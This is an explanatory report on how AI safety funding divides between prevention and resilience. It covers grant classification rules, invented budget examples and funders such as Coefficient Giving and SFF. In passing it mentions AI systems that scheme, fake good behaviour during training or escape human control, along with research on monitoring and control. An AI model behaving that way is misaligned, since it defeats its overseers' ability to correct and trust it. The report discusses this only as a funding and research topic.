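# How AI Safety Money Is Divided Between Prevention and Resilience

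## Prevention and resilience as two ways to spend on AI safety

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, governments and companies spend to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence may do. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to biological weapons and, in the most extreme case, people losing control of highly capable systems. Funders can spend on prevention, which means working on AI systems themselves so that fewer dangerous ones exist or reach people who would misuse them, or on resilience, which means strengthening the hospitals, power grids, elections and other things that an AI system, or someone using one, could damage.

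Two grants from public bodies illustrate the difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. One of the fund's 60 awards went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for work on a system called Scientist AI. LawZero is trying to improve how a model judges the reliability of information and to make its reasoning easier for people to inspect. One component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can tell fact from opinion. The grant pays for research on how to build a model that people can supervise, but the research won't make anyone safer until a developer builds a model that way.

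The other grant pays for defences on the power grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, from August 2026, describes four projects funded by the US Department of Energy. One of them, CyPhyAI, will combine network data with physical readings from the grid to choose a response to an attack. It will then either recommend the response to operators or carry it out, in time to stop one failure from causing a wider outage. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out the programme behind the award, whose first aim is to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI. If CyPhyAI works, it will protect the grid whether the attacker rented, stole or downloaded a model, but it will not make any model safer.

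### The basic terms

Prevention is spending that acts on AI systems, their developers, or access to those systems. It has two parts, alignment and capability control. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight, as in LawZero's project. Capability control limits which AI capabilities developers build and release, and which ones outsiders can obtain. This includes legal rules for developers, a company's decision to hold back a model, and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.

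Resilience is spending on anything outside the AI system that lets society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to AI-related harm. The UK institute calls this systemic AI safety. Its call for proposals, reproduced in *AI Safety Institute* by the University of Cambridge centre C2D3, refers to "safeguarding the societal systems and critical infrastructure into which AI is being deployed". Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists protecting energy or healthcare systems from an AI-enabled cyberattack as one example, and Sandia is doing roughly this.

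Some grants serve both prevention and resilience, and for others there is no evidence of which one they serve. These grants usually fund general training for new researchers or field-building (growing a research community). This money counts as unassigned spending.

AI-labelled spending, which the funder itself describes as a response to AI, also differs from ordinary budgets for cybersecurity, health or emergencies. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) reports up to $7 million from a US health research agency for software that keeps hospital equipment secure. Vanderbilt describes the threat as cyberattacks on devices such as ventilators, monitors and pumps. The software might well stop an attacker who has AI help, but on that description the grant belongs to general health security. Any total for resilience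 depends heavily on whether it includes such money.

### Capability modification and adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of the two approaches. It breaks the path to an AI-related harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), the capability becomes available to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do harm (use), that use causes immediate harm (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact).

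Anything that acts on development or diffusion is, in their terms, a capability-modifying intervention. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one, and so is releasing it in stages. Adaptation covers the remaining three steps. Its definition depends on holding something fixed: adaptation reduces the expected damage from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It comes in three forms:

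- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, by denying the attacker some resource or by a credible threat of punishment.
- Defence takes the harmful use as given and lowers the chance or the extent of the initial harm.
- Remedy takes the initial harm as given and reduces what follows from it.

One of the paper's worked examples is cyberterrorism. Future AI systems could help a small group without state backing attack critical infrastructure. States have already carried out such attacks without AI, and the paper cites those that disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities. In this example, the use is the attack, the initial harm is infrastructure going offline or suffering lasting damage, and the impact is loss of life, economic damage or a threat to national security.

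For avoidance, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements for tracking and prosecuting cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders inside critical systems. For defence, they suggest AI tools that find and patch security holes before an attacker does, and networks through which organisations share information about attacks. For remedy, they suggest compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid. They offer these measures only to illustrate how to use the framework, without claiming that they are good ones. Some projects fit more than one category. CyPhyAI is both defence and remedy because it is supposed to catch an attack and stop the resulting failures from spreading.

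The paper gives no formula, but the adaptation steps behave roughly like a product:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts to cause harm, defence lowers their success rate, and remedy lowers the damage per success. In an invented example, ten attempts a year with a 20% success rate and £50 million of damage per success give an expected loss of £100 million a year. Backup systems that halve the damage per success would save £50 million a year. If capability control had already cut the attempts from ten to one, the same systems would save only £5 million. The value of money spent on resilience therefore depends on how well prevention is working, and vice versa, so a sensible funder would consider both when deciding how to split a budget.

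The product also shows the limit of resilience. If a harm is so severe that nobody recovers from it, remedies can't help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says some preparation may help even then. Containing an AI system that had escaped human control might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure. This would itself do great harm, but a society able to live through the shutdown would be in a position to order it.

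Bernardi and colleagues compare their two categories to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. For AI they give no figure, only a judgement that efforts against the risks of more advanced systems "predominantly focus on capability-modifying interventions". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes the stronger claim that discussion of AI safety "has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment". Both claims are about attention, which may not match how money is divided.

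Capability modification corresponds closely but not exactly to prevention, and adaptation to resilience. In their loss-of-control example, Bernardi and colleagues include research on making AI systems act as people wish in the defence category, but by the definitions above it is alignment. They also use "resilience" only for society's capacity to adapt, not for the measures themselves.

### Resilience in the International AI Safety Report

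The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a more official definition of societal resilience. The report is a scientific assessment whose advisory panel consists of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides resilience into four functions. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, and recovery restores normal service afterwards. Adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. (Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for their whole framework, not just one function.) The report's examples include the following.

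| Function | Biological or chemical attack | Cyberattack | Synthetic media and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Multi-factor authentication, regular checks for weaknesses | Media literacy, disclosure of synthetic content |
| Absorb | Early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups run | Real-time detection and labelling |
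| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoring systems from offline backups | Corrections and notices to the public |
| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity governance | Incentives for security measures, incident reporting | Legal liability for undisclosed synthetic content |

Most of these measures predate modern AI, and the report says its examples draw on precedents from risks that didn't involve AI. This is one reason resilience spending is harder to count than alignment spending. An alignment grant is nearly always about AI, while a vaccine stockpile protects against both natural and AI-designed pathogens.

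Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) divide the subject differently. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, they propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its coping capacity (emergency services, medical stockpiles) and its adaptive capacity (longer-term policies, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA). They point out that people use "resilience" for an attribute, a process and an outcome. When they applied the framework to Australia, they could hardly say whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no agreed ideal to compare it with. The amount spent on resilience is an input, so it is even weaker evidence of the outcome.

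None of these works treats resilience as a replacement for prevention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls resilience necessary for long-term risk management, "particularly when prevention is difficult", and Bengio and colleagues describe it as one of several layers.

### Who pays, and when money counts as spent

Foundations, such as OpenAI's non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, give away their own money. Donor advisers look for promising grants and recommend them to people who hold the money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises its partner organisation, Good Ventures, and more than 20 other philanthropists. Governments spend public money, often through research agencies and national laboratories. Safety institutes are public bodies that study advanced AI themselves, and some, like the British one, also make grants. Companies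 contribute too, sometimes in kind. For example, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* offers training and access to its cyber-defence service to people who protect water systems and local government, and the cash value of this support is not obvious.

The sums these funders announce refer to different stages of funding. A pledge is a public promise. A commitment is an internal decision to pay. An award is a grant to a named recipient, and a disbursement is money that has left the funder's account. The same pound or dollar can pass through all four stages, so adding figures from different stages can count it more than once.

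A British programme shows how easily the same money can be counted twice. In May 2024 the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* offered "up to £8.5 million" for research on systemic AI safety. Later the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* named 20 projects in that programme, with up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Adding the two figures would give £12.5 million, which is more than the government had promised.

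The OpenAI Foundation's figures also include smaller sums within larger ones. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* commits $50 million to community organisations in 2026, as part of a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. On 1 October 2026 its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named the 163 non-profits that will share the $50 million. These are not safety grants, but they show how one sum can appear in three places. The foundation has made a much larger promise of $25 billion for health research and AI resilience combined. In December 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would pay this out. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that by 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its resilience programme,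 about half of one percent of the $25 billion.

Money counted at one stage may also never reach the next. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $45 Million to Protect Americans From Cyber Threats* warns that selecting a project for negotiations does not commit the department to funding it, and that it may withdraw at any time before the award. Timing is a smaller problem. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for work on making AI systems safer. A count of awards puts the full amount in 2025, while a count of disbursements spreads it over the two years. The serious error is to compare pledges for one category with awards for the other, because the split between prevention and resilience then mostly reflects how far each funder has got in making its awards.

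### Why the duration of the risk might matter

Even with clean figures, whether the split makes sense could depend on the duration of AI risk, meaning how long the danger from advanced AI lasts. Duration is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI arrives. A funder who expects a few dangerous years, ending once researchers have solved alignment or governments have secure control of the technology, has reason to spend nearly everything on preventing a disaster in those years, since a stronger grid or a national network for detecting pathogens may take most of that time to build. A funder who expects the danger to be permanent has more reason to spend on resilience. If prevention has a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance of no failure is about 94% over three years but only 36% over fifty, even before allowing for the argument that limits on capabilities weaken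 with time. Some failure is therefore likely over fifty years, and defences that would still work afterwards look like a better purchase. Each view of duration can also support the opposite choice. A funder who thinks prevention will fail within the short period may want stockpiles and backup power at once, and one who expects permanent danger may value alignment research all the more because its results stay useful for decades.

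## How to decide which kind a grant is

Comparing a funder's spending with its view of how long AI risk will last requires sorting its grants first. Funders use "prevention" and "resilience" in different senses, so the rule here sorts grants by what the funded project works on. It applies to any grant that the funder presents as a response to AI, and it consists of three questions in a fixed order.

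1. Do the public details show what work the grant will pay for? If they don't, it is unassigned.
2. Does the work act on an AI system, its developer or access to the system? If so, it is prevention.
3. Does the work act on anything else, such as a hospital or a worker's income, to reduce the harm that AI does? If so, it is resilience.

Some grants pay for both prevention and resilience. If the budget lists an amount for each, each amount is counted in its own category. Otherwise, the whole grant is unassigned.

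A grant can usually be classified by imagining that its project succeeds completely. The grant is for prevention if a model would then behave differently or fewer people could get hold of it, and for resilience if the same people would have the same model but it would do less damage. Bernardi and colleagues set this second condition for adaptation, and it agrees with the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, where "defensive technologies" reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. Research often changes nothing by itself, so a research grant is classified by what the researchers are studying.

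Others draw the line by timing. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* treats prevention as whatever stops a dangerous system from being deployed, and resilience as whatever helps after deployment but before an existential threat. Its examples of resilience include mechanisms to shut down a dangerous AI system and plans to contain one. By the rule above, a shutdown mechanism is prevention because it acts on the AI system and keeps it under human control. A plan for running hospitals while the data centres are off would be resilience.

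What a grant works on is easier to find in a public description than when its results will be used. Sorting by timing appeals to a funder who expects prevention to fail and wants to know what will still be useful afterwards. But it requires a forecast of when people will use a measure, and a monitor that catches misbehaviour in testing may also catch it after release. Even for sorting by what a grant works on, the description may not be enough. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, to study how the government could see more of what AI developers are doing, spot early warning signs and respond to incidents. Founders Pledge calls this resilience. However, watching developers is prevention, and responding to incidents could be either. The description doesn't give a separate budget for each, so the grant is unassigned.

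### Biosecurity and cybersecurity

The rule can depart far from everyday English, as it does for DNA synthesis screening. Biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker with an AI-designed pathogen might have to do the same. Screening software flags dangerous sequences so that the supplier can refuse the order, and some suppliers also check who the customer is. Most people would call this prevention, because if it works, there is no attack.

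Bengio and colleagues nevertheless list it under resilience. The rule also puts it there, because the money changes what the supplier does and leaves the model as it was. Bernardi and colleagues would call it avoidance, since it denies the attacker a resource, and they compare such measures to "deterrence by denial" in military strategy. A biosecurity official could reasonably sort grants by whether the harm occurs, and keep "resilience" for vaccines and hospital beds, which help once people are ill. A grant to make a model refuse to design the pathogen would be prevention on either view.

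Grants for AI tools for cyber defenders are hard to classify because the money pays for an AI system. Google's Big Sleep, for example, is an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that it foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A grant for a tool like this is resilience because the AI is only an instrument that defenders use to repair other software.

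A grant for deciding who gets a model first can fund both kinds of work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier systems in stages and point out that defenders with the best models could fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Holding the model back from everyone else is capability control, while helping a water company use it is resilience. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for finding flaws also helps people who want to exploit them, which is one objection to the whole resilience category. A grant for such a tool could leave society less safe, but it would still be a resilience grant, because the classification depends on the type of work funded, not on whether the work succeeds.

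Protecting model weights uses much the same methods as other cyber defence. A firewall is resilience if it protects a hospital, but prevention if an AI developer installs it to stop thieves from copying a model, because it then limits access to the AI. Bernardi and colleagues count leaks and theft among the ways safeguards fail, and note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

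Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, describes a more recent example. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies, aimed at risks such as leaks from their labs. This is also prevention. An analyst who tracks spending by profession might count all of this money as cybersecurity, and so as resilience. That would help in planning for a shortage of security engineers, but it would hide whether the engineers were working to stop a model from leaking or to protect the public from it.

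### Evaluations and training

An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it helps a novice plan a cyberattack. The test leaves the model unchanged, and its results can serve prevention or resilience. A developer might use them to delay a release, or a hospital might use them to learn which attacks to expect. Under the rule, a grant for evaluations counts as prevention, because the researchers are studying an AI system and the developer is usually best placed to act on what they find.

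The rule's classification of evaluations is its least certain. Bengio and colleagues list third-party audits before deployment among their resilience measures, and Bernardi and colleagues treat evaluations as one source of the early information that society needs in order to adapt. These are good grounds for counting evaluations as resilience.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, nine are prevention, including Apollo Research's monitor for scheming, which is an AI agent's covert pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend. A California Institute of Technology project to detect biological threats is resilience. The remaining project, at Morgan State University, compares how people perform in cybersecurity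 operations with and without AI tools. Its title doesn't show which kind it is, because the results could inform either a developer's safeguards or a defender's purchases.

At least five of the nine prevention projects are evaluations or benchmarks. Counting those five as resilience would raise the number of resilience grants from one to six of the 11. The announcement doesn't give amounts for individual projects, so it is impossible to say how much money this would reclassify.

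Training programmes raise a different problem because the work they lead to hasn't happened yet. BlueDot Impact began by training people in AI safety and now gives grants to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity. Manifund counted 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million as of 1 November 2026. Someone who uses such a grant to change careers might join an alignment team or work on detecting outbreaks. If there is no record of where the recipients went, the money is left unassigned.

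A course that prepares people for only one kind of work is easier to sort. A fellowship in alignment research is prevention, and a course that teaches water companies to defend their systems is resilience. BlueDot's list of projects that it wants someone to start is a reason to be cautious about counting all training in the field as prevention. In November 2026, all ten projects on the list were in biosecurity, although BlueDot said that AI safety projects would follow. Some people would still count all training as prevention because they assume that most trainees end up working on AI models, and they may be right about where trainees end up.

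### Children and displaced workers

Research on children's use of chatbots can fall into any of the three categories. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes a $5 million programme on people aged 13 to 17, with grants of up to $1 million each. A project on a chatbot's safeguards or design would count as prevention, while one on AI literacy or support for parents and teachers would count as resilience. A study of how chatbot use affects friendships would be unassigned unless its plan showed a clear target, because the findings might inform both the product and the advice to schools.

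The whole $5 million can't be assigned to either category until OpenAI names the winning projects. It arguably counts as prevention already, because OpenAI wants the evidence to inform its products and may prefer proposals that involve ChatGPT. It could also be left out, because a study of teenagers' self-esteem is very different from the catastrophic risks that many AI safety funders have in mind, although OpenAI published the call under the heading of safety.

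Help for displaced workers is easier to sort, but it matters because of the amount of money involved. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit the OpenAI Foundation to an initial $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI. They mention support for people looking for jobs, easier access to unemployment insurance, insurance against lost wages, and retraining. These measures act on workers and public institutions, so they count as resilience under the rule. They also count as resilience in Bengio and colleagues' scheme, because unemployment insurance helps society absorb the shock and retraining helps it recover.

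The best argument for leaving out the $250 million in help for workers is that it is ordinary social policy, because a worker can lose a job to an AI system that is doing exactly what its developer and user intended. That sum is nearly twice what the foundation was finalising for its AI resilience programme in June 2026, so whether to count it could easily affect the resilience total more than every other decision about how to sort the foundation's grants. Any total for resilience should show help for workers on a separate line.

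Retraining may also achieve little, but it would still count as resilience spending. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) mentions a study of 23 million participants in US federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation.

### An invented $100 million fund

An invented fund shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that it gives away $100 million in a year:

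- $40 million for alignment research
- $15 million for model evaluations
- $10 million for the security of model weights
- $20 million for general training
- $10 million for DNA synthesis screening
- $5 million for incident response, to help hospitals and utilities deal with AI-assisted attacks

Under the rule, $65 million counts as prevention (alignment, evaluations and weight security) and $15 million as resilience (screening and incident response). The $20 million for training is unassigned. The table shows the result when someone else sorts the same six items.

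| Sorting choice | Prevention ($m) | Resilience ($m) | Unassigned ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| Screening and training both count as prevention | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Training counts as resilience | 65 | 35 | 0 |

The resilience share of the same grants ranges from 5% to 35%, depending on whether training and screening count as resilience. Training accounts for 20 percentage points of the difference and screening for the other 10. Counting evaluations as resilience as well as training would raise the share to 50%.

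Listing the training money as a separate, unassigned amount is more honest than leaving it out of the calculation. Without it, resilience would be $15 million out of $80 million, or about 19%. But leaving it out amounts to assuming that the trainees will divide between prevention and resilience in the same proportion as the rest of the money, and nothing in the budget supports that.

Comparing funders by the shares they publish is risky because they may classify grants differently. One funder could report 15% for resilience and another 30% even if their grants were identical, because only the second counted evaluations as resilience.

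### Misleading labels and double counting

Sorting grants by the funder's label instead of by their content causes another error. Suppose the invented fund puts its evaluations, screening and incident response in a programme called "AI resilience". Anyone who sorts by that name will record $30 million of resilience, twice the amount the rule gives. This could easily happen with real grants, since the OpenAI Foundation includes independent testing and evaluations in its AI resilience work.

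Labels can mislead in the opposite direction too. The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants pay for resilience, despite the word "safety" in their name. The Societal Resilience Fund, from Microsoft and OpenAI, pays for both kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues describe its $2 million as support for work such as watermarking AI-generated media and educating people about risks. The education is resilience, but a watermark that a developer builds into a model's output is prevention. Bernardi and colleagues likewise class measures that make AI output easier to identify as changes to the AI system.

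Double counting is a separate problem that arises when one funder gives money to another that makes its own grants. 360Giving, which maintains a common format for publishing grant data, gives an example. A funder gives £1 million to a local organisation, which passes it on in smaller grants. If both publish their grants, the area appears to have received £2 million.

AI safety has many such chains. FAR.AI, a research organisation, says in *Grantmaking* that a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, pays for its own grant programme. Once FAR.AI has given all of that away, someone could mistakenly count the money twice and get $24 million.

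Pooled funds are harder to count without duplication. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and the UK AI Security Institute puts the whole fund at more than £27 million, with over a dozen backers. Adding together OpenAI's grant, the fund's total and its 60 awards would count some of the money three times. Subtracting each backer's share would solve this if the shares were public, but Manifund found no figure for the share from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, another backer. Funding to help workers can also be counted more than once. Axios reports that Raise Us, an American effort to prepare workers for AI, has secured $500 million from supporters that include the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation's contribution comes out of its $250 million for economic work, adding the two sums would count that contribution twice.

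Manifund warns that its table may count some money more than once in this way, but doubts that this changes the overall picture much. That is plausible for the total, but the split between prevention and resilience can still shift if regranting is more common on one side. Suppose the invented fund gives half of its alignment money to an organisation that passes it all on, and someone counts the money at both steps. Prevention rises to $85 million, the total rises to $120 million, and the resilience share falls from 15% to 12.5%. In this example, the error is much smaller than the one caused by disagreements over how to sort grants.

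Counting each sum at only one point in the chain avoids double counting. The best point is the award to the people who do the work, because its description shows what the money is for. When those awards are not public, the payment to the intermediary has to be counted instead, and it will often be unassigned. The choice is harder when the intermediary also spends money on its own work. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years as general support, which can pay for staff and courses as well as grants. Counting only BlueDot's grants would miss those costs, but adding its $9.15 million in grants to the $25.6 million could count some of the money twice. Because BlueDot has other donors, the overlap could be anything from zero to $9.15 million.

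## What the main private funders of AI safety pay for

Coefficient Giving publishes yearly totals for both AI safety and biosecurity, so it is the easiest private funder to measure. Its AI total covers technical safety, security and field-building, and biosecurity is the closest thing it has to a resilience budget. The table uses figures from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). These figures are commitments, so some of the money will reach recipients in later years.

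| Year | AI safety, security and field-building ($m) | Biosecurity ($m) | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | 15% |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 | 16% |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected for the full year | Over 150 so far | Periods differ |

Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025, so biosecurity's share barely moved.

The 2026 figures can't be used to extend the series, because the $1 billion is a forecast for the full year and the $150 million is what the biosecurity team had committed when the post appeared. Biosecurity's share of the combined total is 13%, which looks like a decline, but it would be 18% if the $150 million covers eight months and the team keeps up that pace, reaching $225 million by December. Neither percentage is very reliable, because large commitments are spread unevenly over time. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI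 portfolio, $1 million more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's earlier forecasts for 2026 also proved too low. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would be busy helping to start new organisations. Six months later, it forecast that AI giving for the year would be nearly three times the 2025 total. The biosecurity team had expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026 and passed $150 million months before the end of the year.

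Coefficient Giving is in a rush mainly because it thinks very capable AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Neither is a reason to favour prevention over resilience, and the budgets for both have grown quickly.

### What the AI total contains

Less than half of the AI total goes to technical safety research. According to the chief executive's letter, that research received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, when it was spread across more than 200 grants. That leaves $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 for security, field-building and anything else the totals include. Under the sorting rule, technical safety research and the security of model weights count as prevention, but general field-building is unassigned. The published totals don't separate security from field-building, so the whole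 remainder stays unassigned for now.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety (prevention) | 46 | 157 | 38% |
| Rest of the AI total (unassigned) | 122 | 194 | 47% |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | 16% |

In 2025 the unassigned money was three times the size of the biosecurity budget. If even a modest amount of it went to resilience work, such as training for people who defend power grids, that would change the split more than any decision about which biosecurity grants to count. Most of the unassigned money probably supports prevention, since Coefficient Giving describes the whole portfolio as AI safety and security, but nobody can check that from the totals.

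It is also unclear whether the totals include AI governance, which covers laws, standards and international agreements. The September post describes them as technical safety, security and field-building, without mentioning governance. However, My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists governance and policy among the areas the fund supports. Coefficient Giving has also run a separate call for governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, with grants typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year. If the totals leave out governance, biosecurity's true share is lower. Adding an invented figure of $50 million for governance grants in 2025, for example, would reduce it from 16% to 14%. Most governance work aimed at AI developers would count as prevention.

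The individual grants that Coefficient Giving named in September lean heavily towards prevention. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. This is its largest AI safety grant ever, and roughly equals everything its biosecurity team had committed in 2026 by then. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to) and on models that fake good behaviour during training.

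Two other grants are harder to classify. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years for benchmarks, data and new programmes on the economics of AI. Benchmarks count as prevention under the rule, but economic research could help governments prepare for job losses, so the grant is unassigned because there is no breakdown. An initial $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. This is field-building, although mathematicians seem much more likely to end up working on alignment than on resilience. The four grants total just over $300 million, of which at least $230 million is for prevention.

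Adding up published grants will probably underestimate these totals, because some grants aren't public. Manifund based its own figure on the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, and says it doesn't know how much the non-public grants add.

### How much of the biosecurity money is resilience to AI

Some of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity money pays for work on AI systems, which is prevention, and some pays for defences that would be worth having even if nobody had built an AI system. Its biosecurity budget is therefore a convenient but inaccurate measure of its spending on resilience.

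The range of work is clearest in the biosecurity team's call for projects, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May. It set out four areas:

- Transmission suppression means cutting the number of germs people breathe in, with protective equipment, air filters or disinfectant vapours.
- Technical safeguards and governance covers dangerous technologies, including AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon.
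- Policy and advocacy includes persuading governments to stockpile respirators or to require DNA synthesis screening.
- Field-building pays for fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into biosecurity.

Suppressing transmission counts as resilience under any definition. The team has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respiratory protection for people who keep critical infrastructure running, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Its ideas for future projects include an air-freshener gel that disinfects a room and a do-it-yourself air cleaner that uses household textiles as its filter. Like vaccine stockpiles, these measures would also help in a natural pandemic.

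The safeguards area includes both prevention and resilience. DNA synthesis screening is resilience under the rule, while software that detects people asking a model for help with a weapon is prevention. For projects where AI and biology meet, the team is mainly interested in evaluations rigorous enough to prompt action and in safeguards against misuse of AI, both of which are largely prevention. So the more closely biosecurity spending is linked to AI, the more it tends to be prevention rather than resilience.

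Mirror bacteria, another of the team's priorities, are a threat that doesn't depend on AI. They would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. No one has made any yet, though AI could help someone do so sooner. The proposed responses, such as keeping the technology out of reach and preparing for germs that are everywhere in the environment, would make sense even without AI.

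The programme's age is a reason to leave at least part of its budget out of AI-labelled spending. According to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving began its biosecurity work five years before COVID-19 and has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. Concern about today's AI systems can't explain all of that. But when it announced the call, Coefficient Giving (2026) gave the possibility that AI could lower the barriers to novel biological weapons as one of its reasons. A funder that buys respirators partly because of AI can reasonably call them a response to AI, even if its programme began with a different purpose.

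These choices can easily halve the resilience share. For example, the $65 million for 2025 might have been split equally between evaluations and other work on AI systems, defences that the team bought because of AI, and defences it would have bought regardless. Only the second group is AI-labelled resilience, and it would come to about $22 million, or 5% of the AI and biosecurity total. Counting both kinds of defence would give 10%. The real proportions are unknown, but the 16% in the table is probably too high for AI-labelled resilience unless the AI total also includes some.

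The chief executive's letter describes a "four-pillared plan" for biosecurity: protective equipment, buildings in which germs spread less easily, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. All four are forms of resilience. However, the call for projects places detection and medical countermeasures outside the team's core priorities and says such proposals are much less likely to succeed. It treats food stockpiles and ways of producing food without agriculture the same way.

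### Preparing for social and economic effects

A smaller programme fits the definition of AI-labelled resilience better than most of biosecurity does. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an age of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on a vast scale. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the expected budget is $10 million to $30 million, and the money is for studying and preparing for AI's effects on health, economies and policy, especially in poorer countries, rather than for building AI tools.

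Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) includes, as an example, technical assistance to help emerging economies' labour markets withstand disruption from AI. This is resilience, and AI is the stated reason for it. Another example is building clinical-trial and regulatory systems in poorer countries before AI-enabled treatments outpace them. This is harder to classify because it is mainly about receiving the benefits of AI, which is neither prevention nor resilience.

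Even if the whole programme went to resilience, it would equal only 1% to 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety, security and field-building in the same year. The programme's funding is also an expected allocation, which is an earlier stage than the commitments in the table.

None of this shows that anyone at Coefficient Giving decided to give biosecurity 15% or 16%. The chief executive describes a tradition of giving money where the next dollar does the most good, mainly within causes and only sometimes across them. If each team funds every grant that meets the standard, the split results from hundreds of separate decisions. It also depends on who is available to make those decisions, and the September post names staff time as the main obstacle to having more impact. A field with few grantmakers, or few organisations that can use large grants, will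 receive less money than other fields, even from a funder who considers it equally important.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes its decisions in a more unusual way. It organises rounds in which invited evaluators, called Recommenders, advise a donor on where to give. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only donor in the 2025 round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the procedure:

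1. Each of the twelve Recommenders estimates how valuable further funding would be for each applicant, and revises the estimates after talking to the others.
2. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how valuable it would be to defer to each Recommender.
3. Software uses all these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money, which leads to a recommended sum for each organisation. Tallinn can make some final adjustments.

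The process is designed to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable. That should help minority interests such as food security after a catastrophe, since one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to get an applicant funded.

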